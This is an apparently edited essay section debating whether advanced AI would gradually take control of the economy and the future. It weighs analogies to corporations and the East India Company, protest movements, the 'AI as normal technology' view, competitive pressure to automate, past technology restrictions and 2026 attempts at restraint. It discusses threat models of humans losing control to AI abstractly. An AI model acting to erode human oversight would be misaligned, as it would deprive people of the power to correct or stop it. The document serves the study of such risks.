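Grace tests the standard argument for catastrophe by replacing "AI" with "corporations". Corporations are goal-directed, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the right goal. They seek power, and they can do things far beyond any individual's ability. By the same reasoning, corporations would take control of the future and ruin it. They do cause serious problems, but people and other organisations keep them more or less under control. If the reasoning leads to a false conclusion about corporations, it is not enough to show that AI would cause a catastrophe.

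One reply is that corporations consist of people, or aren't clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace accepts that this could be right, but says the argument about AI must then include these differences as premises. Jenner and Treutlein name some of them. A corporation employs only a small part of humanity and has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest. Its employees only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate, so it cannot increase its abilities as far as an AI system might. They think economic competition could also lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but much more slowly than AI is improving, if at all.

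In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc makes a similar comparison with nation-states. States pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and fight wars, but this alone gives little reason to think they will destroy humanity. Anyone who predicts destruction should describe how conflict would lead to it, such as through nuclear weapons and leaders who would use them. Svarc is criticising a paper by Cappelen and colleagues on how humanity might survive AI, but the same standard is fair for the byproduct argument.

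Probably the most important difference is that corporations depend on human staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, some resigned, and the company decided not to renew it. Staff can also leak documents or testify in court. An automated company would have hardly anyone who could do these things. It could also copy its best manager overnight and make decisions faster than a regulator could read them. The version of the byproduct argument with many competing firms meets Grace's demand, because in that version firms stop needing people. But courts, taxes, rival firms and customers also restrain corporations, and these restraints could remain for a while after the human workforce is gone.

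One corporation, the East India Company, escaped control for a long time. It began to rule Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century and went on taxing it during the famine of 1770, which killed millions. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 soldiers. The British Parliament gradually brought it under control, but took over its territories only in 1858, after a major rebellion. Parliament could do this because the company depended on a British charter and British officers. The people of Bengal, who suffered most, had no vote in Parliament. A corporation can therefore be considered under control because the powerful are safe from it, even while other people starve.

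### Protest, conflict and reversal

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises stories of slow decline for treating society as passive. It examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms build up until society collapses. Both describe feedback that makes the risk worse, but Jedlička argues that they leave out feedback that would reduce it, such as protest, political conflict and changes of policy.

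People who expected to lose control of AI might organise to prevent it, so the prediction could turn out false because people believed it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. This break could slow or stop the technology. It could also divide society between people whose incomes depend on AI and people whom AI has made poorer.

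There are early signs of such resistance. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a nearly five-month strike, and some campaigners have gone on hunger strike against frontier AI development. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers of the Industrial Revolution. The European Union has stronger traditions of protecting workers than the United States, and the Chinese state has tighter control of its companies, so countries are more likely to follow different paths than to share a single worldwide decline.

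The possibility of resistance is a good reason to distrust any account in which people lose power smoothly. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and revolts, and argue that automation would weaken them, so it is too strong to say that gradual accounts ignore resistance. Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit's group expects automated security forces to hold back a revolution, and accepts that governments might suppress an uprising and so keep the existing order in place for decades.

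The historical examples show that protest is most likely to succeed while the economy still needs the protesters, which may be well before most people feel threatened. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, lost to soldiers and a law that made machine-breaking punishable by death. The authorities also executed 19 of the Swing rioters, farm labourers who attacked threshing machines from 1830, and transported about 500 to Australia. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and judged the Swing riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Farmers could go back to threshing by hand because labourers were still available. The Hollywood writers likewise won because the studios still needed scripts from them.

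### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more reassuring account in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and reject treating it as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. On catastrophic risks, he concludes that "we have work to do but we're on track", and he recommends making society more resilient while encouraging people to use AI.

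The essay distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption, which is much slower. According to the critical post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, it also predicts that people and organisations will mostly keep control, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. If so, people would have many chances to correct mistakes. In October 2023, for example, a driverless car belonging to Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi project the following year. The service was easier to stop because one accident had made the danger plain, one regulator could act, and few passengers depended on it.

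In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. The following July, Narayanan (2026) added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. By October the essay was well known enough that The Ezra Klein Show spent an episode, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), on whether past technologies provide a road map for AI.

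Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the latest statement of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation. They describe advanced AI as transformative, but expect human and organisational change to limit the pace. They value institutions as a source of stability and want to reform them seriously. They also call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. Their position is less complacent than the word "normal" suggests, and this kind of resilience would make stopping less disruptive.

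The Federal Reserve's finding that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all in 2026 suggests that adoption is slow. Slow adoption is strong evidence against the sudden version of the byproduct argument, but weaker evidence against the slow version, which could take decades and still leave people unable to do without the machines.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly every part of this account. It denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, that there are strict speed limits on progress, and that people could make AI safe by controlling it without aligning it. Institutions also slow a technology down only while governments want them to. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the same authors, America and China race to build superintelligence. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out that both countries in that scenario set up special economic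 zones that exempt AI from many of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

The pressure to keep automating might be strong. Suppose that two countries begin with economies of the same size. One restricts automation and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other grows by 18 per cent, the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations. After ten years, the second economy is nearly four times as large as the first. If the first country instead restricts automation for only one year and then also grows by 18 per cent a year, it stays 13 per cent behind. A short pause to fix a particular problem is therefore much easier to accept than permanent restraint, unless the race is so close that a 13 per cent gap would decide it.

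The same competition leads some critics to oppose restraint. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is so unusual, it would be unwise for the West to slow work on its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up work on their offensive ones. This is a reason to keep developing defences, but it does not show that a country needs to automate its farms and factories as fast as possible. Governments could also change the incentives by agreeing to joint restraint and penalising any country that refused.

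### Profitable technologies that people have restricted

Governments did this with the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of the gases. The largest, DuPont, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them and could sell replacements. Treaty members also stopped buying the gases from non-members, and rich countries later paid poorer ones to switch, so countries were worse off outside the treaty than in it.

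Leaded petrol took far longer to stop. American garages began selling it in 1923, and the next year several workers died of poisoning while making the additive. Some cities and states banned leaded petrol for a time, but a federal committee found no good grounds for prohibiting it. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. People were able to end the harm almost a century after the first clear warning because it was gradual enough for them to survive the delay.

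Some restrictions have come earlier. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 per cent not to start up a nuclear power station they had already built. They could do without it because they had plenty of hydropower. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, since many voters distrusted them and food was abundant. Yet Europe kept importing large quantities of modified soya for animal feed, because its farmers had no cheap alternative. In 1974 biologists voluntarily suspended some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and did not resume them until they had agreed on safety rules the following year. Only a small community of researchers had to agree, and nobody was yet making much money from the technique.

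Fossil fuels are the discouraging case, because governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, yet these fuels still supply most of the world's energy. They come from many countries, and people use them for almost everything. Substitutes were expensive for decades, and the worst harm often falls on people who benefit less.

Like the ozone-damaging gases, advanced AI depends on few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Governments could therefore limit the supply of new computing power much more easily than they could ban software, which anyone can copy. In most other ways AI looks more like fossil fuels, because it has uses in nearly every industry and no other product offers the same savings in labour. The ozone hole was also a clear measure of the damage,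 and nobody has an equally clear measure of human influence over the economy.

### Attempts at restraint in 2026

Promises by individual companies have proved weak. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. In November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the statement's organisers cited the dropped commitments among their reasons. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, from The Next Web, lists Steven Pinker among the signatories. The reversal fits the prediction that competition defeats restraint by a single firm, and strengthens the conclusion Swoboda and colleagues drew from the pause that no laboratory joined. It is much weaker evidence about a rule that would apply to every firm at once.

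A lawsuit filed on 12 November seeks a restriction closer to that kind. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations are asking a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. If they won, five of the main American developers would have to stop together, so none would lose business to the other four. But the plaintiffs are asking the court to apply a business practices law very broadly, and its order would not bind laboratories in China.

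On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help people notice a dangerous system sooner, but the agreement gives nobody the power to stop one.

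On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further in principle and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The G20 includes America and China, so an agreement there could reach the countries missing from Paris. However, Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British law on AI, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. For now, British companies can keep replacing people with machines as fast as they like. Even with a human in charge of every system, an economy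 could still come to depend on all of them.
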